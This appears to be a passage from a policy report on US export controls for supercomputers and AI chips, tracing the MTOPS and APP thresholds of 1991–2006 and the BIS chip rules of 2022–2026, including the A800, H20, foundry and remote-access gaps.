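If a court struck down part of the rule, the President could turn to the emergency law from the tariff case. It covers "transactions involving" property in which a foreign national has any interest, and a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips arguably has an interest in them. This wording seems to fit rental better than ECRA's. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court ruled only on tariffs and described prohibiting transactions as a normal use of the law. The President would first have to declare a national emergency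 over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad.

### Domestic compute rules

A federal rule on computing inside the United States would usually have no such protection. Suppose an agency used an older statute to revive the 2023 executive order's reporting requirement for large computing clusters, and counted a cluster of analog chips if it could match 10^20 floating-point operations per second. The cluster's owner could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, arguing that the statute didn't authorise the rule, that the agency had no evidence for its conversion from analog to digital operations, or that it had explained its choice poorly. The judges would interpret the statute for themselves. BIS could write the same conversion into a chip control without facing any of those arguments directly.

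The major-questions doctrine probably wouldn't be an obstacle to a reporting rule, which imposes little burden, but it would be a serious one if the agency used the same old statute to require a licence for every large training run. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by expressly delegating the authority, for example by requiring reports on clusters above a given number of operations "or an equivalent measure that the Secretary prescribes". Judges would then ask whether the Secretary had chosen a reasonable equivalent, which is a much easier test for the agency to pass.

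Domestic rules also stay open to challenge for longer. In Corner Post, another 2024 case, the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for suing over a rule starts only when the rule affects the particular plaintiff (Crowell & Moring, *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies*). If an agency defined computing capacity in 2027, a photonic-chip company that opened in 2034 could still challenge the definition, even though the deadline would have passed for firms affected since 2027. The agency would then have to defend applying a seven-year-old definition to hardware it had not seen when it wrote the rule.

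## Supercomputer export limits, 1991 to 2006: when clusters outran the rules

Congress leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) almost free to rewrite a chip limit today, but it allowed much less freedom over supercomputers. From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department used a single speed score to decide which computers needed an export licence. It raised the limit almost a thousandfold, from 195 in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. By 1999, engineers had linked ordinary computers into systems that scored ten times the limit for civilian buyers in China. The department kept the score for seven more years, and the measure that replaced it doesn't count such systems at all.

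### How MTOPS scored a computer

The score was composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Federal Register notice that replaced it in 2006 reprints the formula, which had three steps:

- Find the fastest rate at which each arithmetic unit in the computer could work.
- Multiply that rate by 1/3 + bits/96, where "bits" is the length of the numbers. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
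- Add up the units, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount. Units that shared memory counted for 75 percent. In a large machine without shared memory, units after the 256th counted for 30 percent.

The second step favoured short numbers. Suppose a unit can perform either two 64-bit operations or four 32-bit operations per clock cycle. The 64-bit operations score 2 × 1 = 2 and the 32-bit operations score 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, and the formula used the higher score. By the early 2000s, cheap processors had special instructions for short numbers, and counting them could overstate a computer's scientific capability by a factor of two. Total processing performance (TPP), the later measure for AI chips, does not have this bias.

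The score also ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, and exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, even experts had trouble agreeing on the right value.

### The limits and the machines of the same years

In January 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Sales to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, its limit was lower for buyers with military or weapons links. The table follows the third tier from 1996. It draws on GAO's audits and on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

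| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers existed | Intel's 386, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s, scored about 6 |
| 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers existed | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Computers of 4,000 to 5,000 were on sale worldwide, according to a 1995 study |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 and 6,500 | |
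| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The fastest mass-market processor scored 3,000 to 4,000, and one of 6,100 was due that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 (in force from March) | 190,000 | One Intel Itanium processor scored 6,500 |
| 2004 | 190,000, unchanged | New desktop computers scored 6,000 to 12,000 |

Between August 2000 and January 2002 the limit rose almost sevenfold, while the score of a leading processor rose only from 6,100 to 6,500, because officials were responding to the number of processors in a computer. They set the 28,000 limit just above an eight-processor machine that they expected to be widely available in early 2001, and the 190,000 limit to match a server with 32 Itanium processors. Each time they relied on industry forecasts of what would soon be on sale. This kept the limit ahead of the market for single machines, but it depended on accurate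 forecasts.

### Ordinary computers joined into one

A buyer who couldn't get a licence for a fast computer could buy many slower ones, connect them into a cluster with standard network equipment and run a program across all of them. Each computer was under the limit, so the exporter didn't need a licence. BIS later added performance density to its AI chip rules to stop buyers from doing the same with small chips.

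In May 1999, the Commerce Department's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000 and wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", according to a GAO report from December 2000. By then the export limit was 28,000 MTOPS. One of GAO's photographs shows a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

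Officials were warned repeatedly about weaknesses in the controls. A classified government study in 1994 predicted that advances in computing would seriously weaken them by the turn of the century. A year later, in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that clustering was already eroding the controls. In December 1997, government, industry and academic experts found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS figure by a factor of two. They still thought the measure usable for single processors, but recommended re-examining any control measure every two years.

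Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Livermore estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers, although connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Operators had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. Some problems, including battlefield tasks that need an answer at once, don't divide well among separate machines. Defense Department offices disagreed about how much these drawbacks mattered. GAO reported in 2002 that the department's science and technology-security policy offices thought clusters had made all the controls ineffective, while its intelligence agency and its Defense Technology Security Administration thought buyers still faced serious obstacles.

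Both sides may have been partly right. A weapons laboratory that could buy any number of ordinary computers could still solve most of its problems, though more slowly and with extra staff. The State Department made this argument and noted that American nuclear laboratories were also moving to distributed networks and larger clusters. On this view, the limit mainly caused delay and inconvenience, and prevented little beyond work on problems that clusters handled badly. An MTOPS limit did not distinguish those problems from the rest.

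### Waiting periods and a unit fixed in law

After the 1996 relaxation, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine, GAO reported in 1998. Congress tightened the rules in November 1997 through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998.

The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

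In August 2000 the President raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. A four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS, a type expected on the market that autumn, was below the licence limit, but its maker still had to notify Commerce and wait. Few notifications led to a licence requirement. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* counted 4,092 computers approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, of which only 141, or 3.4 percent, had required a licence.

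Despite the waiting periods, the government announced five increases to the limit between July 1999 and January 2002. The act had a more serious effect on the measure, which was hard to replace because Congress had written "composite theoretical performance" and MTOPS into the statute. When GAO criticised Commerce in 2002 for keeping an obsolete measure, the department replied that only a new law could replace it. The US had given a similar reason for refusing a European proposal to drop the MTOPS limit in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that agrees common control lists. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

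The obstacle to replacing MTOPS may have been smaller than Commerce believed. The government replaced it in 2006 after sending Congress an ordinary justification and waiting 60 days. The amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* end in October 2000, so Congress doesn't seem to have changed the wording first. The act let the President set another "composite theoretical performance level", and officials apparently came to treat a different formula as another level. Nobody seems to have objected, so this reading was never seriously tested. The European Commission would face a similar question if it tried to replace the FLOP count in the AI Act.

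### What the auditors found

The act required each justification to cover whether foreign suppliers offered computers between the old limit and the new one, every military use of such computers, and what those uses meant for national security. GAO found the justifications inadequate each time.

GAO's criticism began with the 1996 limits, which predated the act. In their study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had judged whether a computer was controllable by its power, size, price, ease of upgrading, sales channels and the number sold. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled after two years on open sale. GAO objected that they offered no empirical evidence and hadn't assessed how other countries would use the machines. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when Goodman and his colleagues considered anything below 4,000 to 5,000 uncontrollable.

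In 2000, GAO found that the President's report mentioned 22 military uses at performance levels up to the new limit, although the government already had a study that listed 172. The report discussed clusters but left out that they had passed the limit.

The 2002 increase had the weakest justification. The President's report named ten companies that would sell 32-processor Itanium servers early that year. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. The estimate came from the industry that wanted the higher limit, and Commerce hadn't checked it with a formal study of foreign suppliers. Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for such studies.

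GAO also learned that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. GAO concluded that the government was releasing almost everything of military value without studying the consequences. One could equally conclude that the controls had little left to protect, since a determined buyer could far exceed 190,000 MTOPS with a large cluster. GAO's two main complaints, that the limits were ineffective and that the government raised them without good reason, are compatible, but they left officials with no limit they could easily defend.

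The Defense Department thought the requirement was unworkable. It told GAO in 2006 that there were too many military applications, and computing changed too fast, for anyone to list every use. GAO replied that the department hadn't asked Congress to change the law. Congress would probably have learned more from a shorter list of the most sensitive uses and the computing power each one needed. Defense officials suggested something similar but didn't include it in the President's report.

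### The search for another measure

The advisory committee considered three replacements, none of which solved the problem of clusters. Counting processors was simple, but nobody agreed on what a processor was, and some processors were far more powerful than others. Electrical power per MTOPS, which Japan used for environmental purposes, depended on the computer's case and disk drives. Linpack, a standard speed test, gave different results under different operating systems, and manufacturers could design for the test.

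Others proposed limits that would adjust automatically. Under a plan from Sandia National Laboratories, the Commerce Department would have determined every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Another plan would have controlled only computers fast enough to make a published list of the world's 500 fastest. Both would have kept up with the market without repeated negotiation, but critics doubted the sales data and objected that sales figures have nothing to do with national security.

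A Defense Department programme was working on a limit based on how fast data moves between processor and main memory, which would have singled out the specialised supercomputers of the time. BIS adopted a related test in 2026, when it included memory bandwidth in its conditions for licensing AI chip exports to China.

### Adjusted peak performance

The advisory committee that had documented the problem in 1999 also wrote the formula that replaced MTOPS. The Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the government's computing needs in 2004, the US proposed a new limit to the Wassenaar states in April 2005, and the states agreed that December. The rule took effect on 24 April 2006, about two years after the government began serious work on the change.

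The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, because vector machines achieved a larger share of their peak speed on real applications. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which suits many scientific problems. The rule defines it by its number of arithmetic units and the size of its internal storage. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

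The licence limit for third-tier countries became 0.75 WT. A vector machine reaches it at 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion, so at the same raw speed a vector machine may need a licence when another machine does not. The formula ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a processor that does only such arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is. The imaginary analog chip, which works with far less precise numbers, would also score zero.

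According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials had collected a great deal of data but couldn't show how they got from it to the 0.75 threshold, because they had not documented the steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. Commerce answered that 360 of the world's 500 fastest systems were already clusters. BIS expected six fewer supercomputer applications over the next six months, a 90 percent drop.

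BIS kept MTOPS in some entries for processors and chip technology. While converting the others, it found a 500 MTOPS limit in a rule about notifying Congress of certain sales. It had repeatedly overlooked this limit when raising the main ones, and the controls in question no longer covered any computer that weak. An agency that repeats a number in many provisions risks missing one when it updates the rest.

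### One machine under both measures

Suppose a computer has 100 single-core processors, each running at 2.6 GHz and performing one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per clock cycle. BIS's guide uses a processor of this speed in several examples.

The old measure treats addition and multiplication as separate units of 2,600 MTOPS each and counts the second at 75 percent, so one processor scores 2,600 + 1,950 = 4,550 MTOPS. If a specially designed fast network connects the 100 processors, the formula counts the first processor in full, the next 15 at 0.75, the next 16 at 0.60 and the other 68 at 0.45. These weights add up to 52.45, and 52.45 × 4,550 is about 239,000 MTOPS. Including shorter operations could only raise the figure.

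Under the new measure, each processor performs 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 trillion. The computer scores 0.3 × 0.0052 × 100 = 0.156 WT.

| The same 100 processors | MTOPS (limit 190,000) | APP (limit 0.75 WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by a specially designed network | About 239,000, licence needed | 0.156, no licence needed |
| In 100 separate computers joined by Ethernet | 4,550, no licence needed | 0.00156, no licence needed |

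The change of measure removed the licence requirement for the first machine. The second never needed a licence, because both formulas gave a cluster on an ordinary network the same score as its fastest single computer. Even with 10,000 computers, the second machine would still score 0.00156 WT.

### Seven to ten years

The new measure came late, although no single date marks the arrival of clusters. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the practice of combining computers to American military researchers in the 1960s, and its commercial spread to the 1990s. The measure arrived in April 2006, ten years and five months after the commissioned study's warning in November 1995, and six years and eleven months after the advisory committee's May 1999 report of a 70,000 MTOPS cluster.

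The new rule also deliberately left out the hardware that had made the old one obsolete. Officials concentrated on vector machines and clusters with proprietary networks, which only a few companies made, and left alone equipment that anyone could buy. This was probably the best choice available by 2006, since controls on network cards and desktop computers would have burdened millions of harmless sales. But it meant accepting that foreign weapons laboratories could assemble large amounts of computing power without a licence. The government would have faced the same choice if it had changed the measure in 1999, but it would have stopped relying on the old one seven years earlier.

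The 1998 act continued to slow changes to the new limit. The Wassenaar states agreed to a higher APP level in December 2009, but the President's report to Congress, which started the waiting period, came fourteen months later, on 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Entries for neural, optical and systolic array computers

The control list also had an entry for unusual types of computer: neural computers, which imitate networks of brain cells; optical computers, which calculate with light; and systolic array computers, which pass data through a grid of simple processors. The entry set no speed limit, so faster chips couldn't make it obsolete, and BIS left it alone in 2006 while converting the limits around it.

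There is little sign that naming neural-network machines early helped when AI hardware became important, because naming a type of machine works only if the technology arrives in the form the drafters imagined. The AI chips that BIS wanted to restrict in 2022 were ordinary digital processors that happened to run neural networks well. BIS wrote a new entry based on their speed instead of relying on the old one for neural-network chips.

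Adding technical detail doesn't remove that risk. The 2006 list also covered "hybrid computers", which combine analog and digital parts. One test required their converters, the circuits that turn analog signals into numbers, to have a resolution of at least 14 bits and make at least 200,000 conversions per second. The imaginary analog chip reads each of its arrays a million times per second, so its converters could be fast enough. But the chip would fail the test if they produced only 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for many AI models.

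## AI chip controls, 2022 to 2026: how fast each rewrite came

BIS took seven to ten years to replace its measure of supercomputers, but it has rewritten its AI chip controls much faster. Nvidia twice designed a data-centre chip to fit under the limits, and BIS restricted each one after about a year. BIS closed a gap involving foreign chip factories within three months of the gap becoming public. It was slowest to deal with Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, which it left unrestricted for four years although a commenter had pointed out the gap soon after the first rule. In 2023 it also deleted the only wording that covered analog and photonic chips.

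Each lag in the table is the time from when the hardware went on sale, or when a gap opened or became public, to when BIS's response took effect.

| What BIS responded to | Response and date | Lag in months | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100, on sale from May 2020 | Limits on speed and on links between chips, October 2022 | 29 | A new entry on the control list | Policy towards China |
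| Nvidia's A800, in production by October 2022 | Link test dropped and density added, November 2023 | About 13 | The quantity | Hardware built to fit the limits |
| Nvidia's H20, on sale from 2024 | Letter to Nvidia, April 2025 | About 12 | The items covered, for one company | Hardware built to fit the limits |
| Taiwanese-made parts in a Huawei chip, reported in October 2024 | Presumption for chips from foundries, January 2025 | 3 | Who has to prove what | Evasion |
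| No new hardware | Case-by-case licensing below two limits, January 2026 | None | Licensing policy | Politics |
| Chips rented abroad, a gap since October 2022 | Licence for data centres with large Chinese customers, November 2026 | 49 | The use covered, with a limit on total TPP | Evasion |

### The link test and the A800

The chip entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China only if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so a fast chip with slow links is less useful for training.

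Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set both limits to cover this chip.

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by missing either one. Euronews (2022) reported on 8 November that the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, with links of 400 gigabytes per second. A spokesperson said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600. The A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, no later than a few weeks after the rule. Nvidia had a head start because BIS had already written to it in August.

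The A800's slower links slowed training only slightly for Chinese buyers. Suppose that in each step of a training run, an A100 calculates for 0.8 seconds and then exchanges data for 0.2 seconds. An A800 calculates just as fast but needs 0.3 seconds for the exchange, so each step takes 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0. A run that takes 50 days on A100s would take 55 on A800s.

According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia also modified its next chip, the H100, and sold it in China as the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed, more than three times the limit.

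### What BIS changed in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the entry through a second interim final rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Dropping the link test was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, since both scored above 4,800. BIS added a performance density test after learning of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

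BIS used part of those 13 months to repair the formula. It had received 43 comments on the 2022 chip rules, and some commenters complained that the measure depended on counting "operations", a word that neither BIS nor the industry defined consistently. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation, as it had for supercomputers in 2006. After working with its information systems committee, it decided instead to simplify the formula into total processing performance (TPP), which exporters could calculate from a datasheet. The text still shows some haste. In a reply to one commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the link test, but the new entry's limits do not include that test.

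The same rule also dealt with evasion, through changes that needed no new measure of the hardware. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

Nvidia again adapted within weeks, this time by using the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. By the end of December, it had a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China that scored just under 4,800.

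### Memory and the H20

Neither version of the entry covered how fast a chip reads its own memory. The 2022 link test expressly excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, which holds a model's weights while the chip is working. A chipmaker could therefore reduce calculating speed, which BIS measured, and keep memory speed.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just outside the rule's second tier. That tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's is 2,368. The tier also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 3.2, but the H20's is about 2.9. Yet the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350.

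The H20's fast memory makes it much better at answering users than its TPP suggests. A chip has to read all of a model's weights to produce each word fragment of an answer. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster for a single user, even though the H100 has almost seven times the TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then do more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

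In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, to the control list as a separate item. For the next few months, an exporter needed a licence to send China a single stack of this memory, but not to send an Nvidia H20 chip with several stacks attached.

BIS closed that gap with a letter rather than a rule, so the published entry stayed as it was. Nvidia told investors that on 9 April 2025 the government had informed it that the H20, and any other Nvidia chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, needed a licence for China. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences. The letter may have been a response to a hardware gap, but its reversal was political, because the chip hadn't changed in those three months.

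### Foundries and the Huawei parts

Many chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The October 2022 rule tried to stop Chinese designers from having restricted chips made abroad. A Chinese company that had used certain American software to design such a chip needed a US licence to send the design out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised recipients of a design to consider checking that this licence existed but did not require them to, so the duty fell mainly on the Chinese designer, which had the least reason to comply.

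In October 2024, news outlets reported that a Huawei AI processor contained parts made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS responded on 16 January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip falls in the strictest tier of the control and is meant for data centres. The presumption doesn't apply to chips from designers that BIS has approved or authorised. For other designers, a foundry can overcome it in certain cases, for example by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

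The foundry rule kept the formula but changed who has to prove that a chip falls outside the controls. A foundry can't easily check a designer's claims about speed, but it can estimate the number of transistors from the chip's area and its own manufacturing process. A presumption based on transistor count also depends less on how a chip calculates than TPP does.

The shortest lag in the table is three months, counted from the news reports. The foundry must have made the parts some time earlier, so the gap was open for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also made a mistake in the licence requirement in the chip entry and published a correction four weeks later.

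In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. The ways open to a foundry or packaging company now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. This change came 22 months after the first version. BIS was again responding to evasion, since neither the chips nor the way foundries make them had changed.

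### Two limits drawn around two products

BIS had deliberately left the 4,800 limit unchanged. One comment on the 2022 rule referred to a speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected the earlier "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals. Officials had followed something like that scale when they raised the supercomputer limit almost a thousandfold. Under a fixed limit, each new generation of chips widens the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy. This was the aim, so the usual complaint that a threshold falls behind the hardware applies less here.

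In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved partway back towards the sliding scale. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. BIS names two qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The limits appear to be based on these products rather than on any estimate of what a Chinese developer could do with them.

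The policy change was a political decision about chips already on sale in the US, and BIS justified it by the need to secure American leadership in AI. Oddly, BIS can now consider a Chinese company's application for its data centre in Shanghai case by case, but it still presumes denial if the same company wants the same chips for a data centre in Spain.

Memory bandwidth became a formal test only for chips that already need a licence. BIS amended its licensing policy but not the entry that determines which chips need a licence. If another company built a chip with the H20's modest speed and twice its memory bandwidth, the published entry would still not cover it.

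BIS made it harder to design a chip to fit the limits. To qualify, a chip must have been commercially available in the US when BIS published the rule, so a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 doesn't qualify even if it meets the limits. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. If Nvidia had faced these conditions in 2022, it could not have sold the A800.

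The rule also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the US. That cap will stop rising when American buyers move on to newer chips, so the policy will tighten over time unless BIS adds another product. The exporter must also show that its Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

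The laboratory has to confirm figures that BIS does not limit, including a chip's link speed and memory capacity. If either later becomes the bottleneck, BIS will already have tested figures for the chips on sale. It had no such figures when it dropped the link test in 2023.

### Four years to reach rented chips

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore still rent chips abroad when the October 2022 chip controls took effect.

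A commenter on the 2022 rule described this gap and cited the 2009 advice. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for ideas, including a duty to check who their customers are. It took another 37 months to issue a rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. By then the political pressure was considerable. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Nvidia had $12 billion in deals with a Chinese company called Megaspeed and that some of those chips may have gone to China. The hardware does not explain the delay. BIS may have doubted its legal authority over rented chips, and it had spent part of the period on the AI Diffusion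 Rule, a worldwide licensing system it later abandoned.

Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the new limit equals about 760 such chips. By the European Commission's formula, 760 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

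This fixed limit will become stricter as chips get faster. A data centre reaches it with about 760 H100s, or about 250 chips that are three times as fast.

A customer might also avoid the limit by dividing its orders. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent it 700 H100s, and none would reach 12,000,000. BIS partly addressed this by adding together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether sites count as linked if their operators are unconnected and the customer's own software links them. Training one model across distant sites is slow, so this route is less attractive than the cluster of ordinary computers was in 1999, but a customer could easily use separate sites to answer users' questions.

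BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, after the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting, so an American cloud company building in Malaysia can avoid the requirement but a Malaysian competitor can't. This change was also a response to evasion, and its usefulness depends on whether smugglers move to another country.

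BIS allowed a 30-day transition for qualifying shipments already on their way. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A company can't stockpile rented computing power as it can chips, but it can use the 90 days to finish training a model and keep it. A developer renting 10,000 H100s for that period could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold.

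### Chips from Google, Huawei and Cerebras

TPP applies to any digital chip, regardless of manufacturer. The entry lists tensor processing units, Google's family of AI chips, alongside the graphics processors that Nvidia sells. Google's Ironwood, announced in 2025, performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 36,900, more than twice the H100's. Google has mostly rented these chips out through its own cloud, so limits on selling them abroad affected it less than Nvidia. The November 2026 rule affects Google more directly, because about 325 Ironwoods in a foreign data centre have a combined TPP of 12,000,000.

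Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 12,800, so the formula puts it in the strictest tier too. BIS claims authority over such a chip if the chip is a direct product of certain American technology, or if the factory that made it relies on equipment that is a direct product of such technology. But BIS can do little to stop a Chinese factory from supplying Chinese buyers. The classification has more effect on foundries outside China, which risk losing their American suppliers if they make the chip.

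Wafer-scale chips are an extreme test of the formula. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor from a silicon wafer that other companies would cut into dozens of chips. It advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for its WSE-3, which gives a TPP of 2,000,000 at 16 bits. Six such chips would reach the new limit for data centres. The advertised figure may include the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero, which the 2022 rule excluded. But even a twentieth of that TPP would be more than twenty times the limit of 4,800.

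The 2022 entry could have missed a wafer-scale processor. Such a chip keeps on the wafer much of the data that other systems send between chips, so it can manage with slower external connections and might not have reached 600 gigabytes per second. When BIS dropped the link-speed test because of the A800, it also closed this loophole for the largest chips.

### The analog wording that BIS deleted

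The 2023 rewrite had the opposite effect on hardware that doesn't calculate digitally. The 2022 entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expressly covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. Its notes listed units that use light, units that use memristors (components whose resistance stores a value) and units that communicate in spikes. Because analog units have no bit length, BIS had exporters multiply the number of operations by 8, whatever the chip's precision.

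Under that version, the maker of the imaginary analog chip could not have argued for 4 bits. Under the notes, each time a unit combined N inputs into an output counted as 2N − 1 operations. Each column in the chip's grids combines 1,000 inputs, or 1,999 operations. With 400 grids of 1,000 columns, each working a million times per second, the total is about 800 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a score of about 6,400, well over 4,800. On a broader reading of the notes, each stored weight is another input, which would double the score. The chip would have needed a licence if its links were also fast enough.

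The 2023 entry, limited to "digital processing units", has no such rule. BIS described the new text as a simplification, which commenters had asked for. Dropping the rule probably made no practical difference at the time, because no company was selling an analog chip anywhere near the limit. But it left BIS with weaker wording for such chips than it had in 2022. The January 2026 and November 2026 rules both measure a chip's speed only by TPP.

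Counting analog operations as 8-bit was crude, because it would overstate the performance of a noisy chip that can distinguish only sixteen levels and understate that of a more precise one. But exporters knew which bit length to use before anyone had built the chip. BIS could restore the rule by deleting the word "digital" from the entry and adding a sentence that sets the bit length of analog operations at 8. The hypothetical chip would then be above 4,800 again.

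## What frequent revision costs and what it buys

Each new version of the US chip rules costs exporters money, even when it closes a real gap. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires BIS's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted", according to the preamble of the AI Diffusion Rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS issued that rule in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and removed most of it in November 2026. The rule's history shows that frequent change can be very costly, but also that much of the cost has little to do with hardware.

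### What exporters complained about

GAO's December 2024 report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* collects companies' complaints about the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. GAO analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and one outside lawyer. Some companies had stopped exporting until they understood the rules, and others had hired staff and lawyers to interpret them. According to one complaint, two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. This matters most in long supply chains, because some companies have thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation.

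The strongest argument for predictable rules is that designing a new chip takes years and a large training run takes months, so a rule can change before either is finished. Products built around the current limits are most at risk. When BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, customers outside China had little reason to take the leftover stock, because they could buy faster chips. The government reversed course in July, so a company that had already scrapped its H20s would have regretted it.

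This argument applies less to small modifications. Nvidia had the A800 in production within weeks of the 2022 rule, because slowing an existing chip's links takes far less work than designing a new chip. BIS has also kept its main speed limit at 4,800 since 2022. A designer who began a chip in 2022 could have predicted the 2026 limit, but not the density test that BIS added in 2023.

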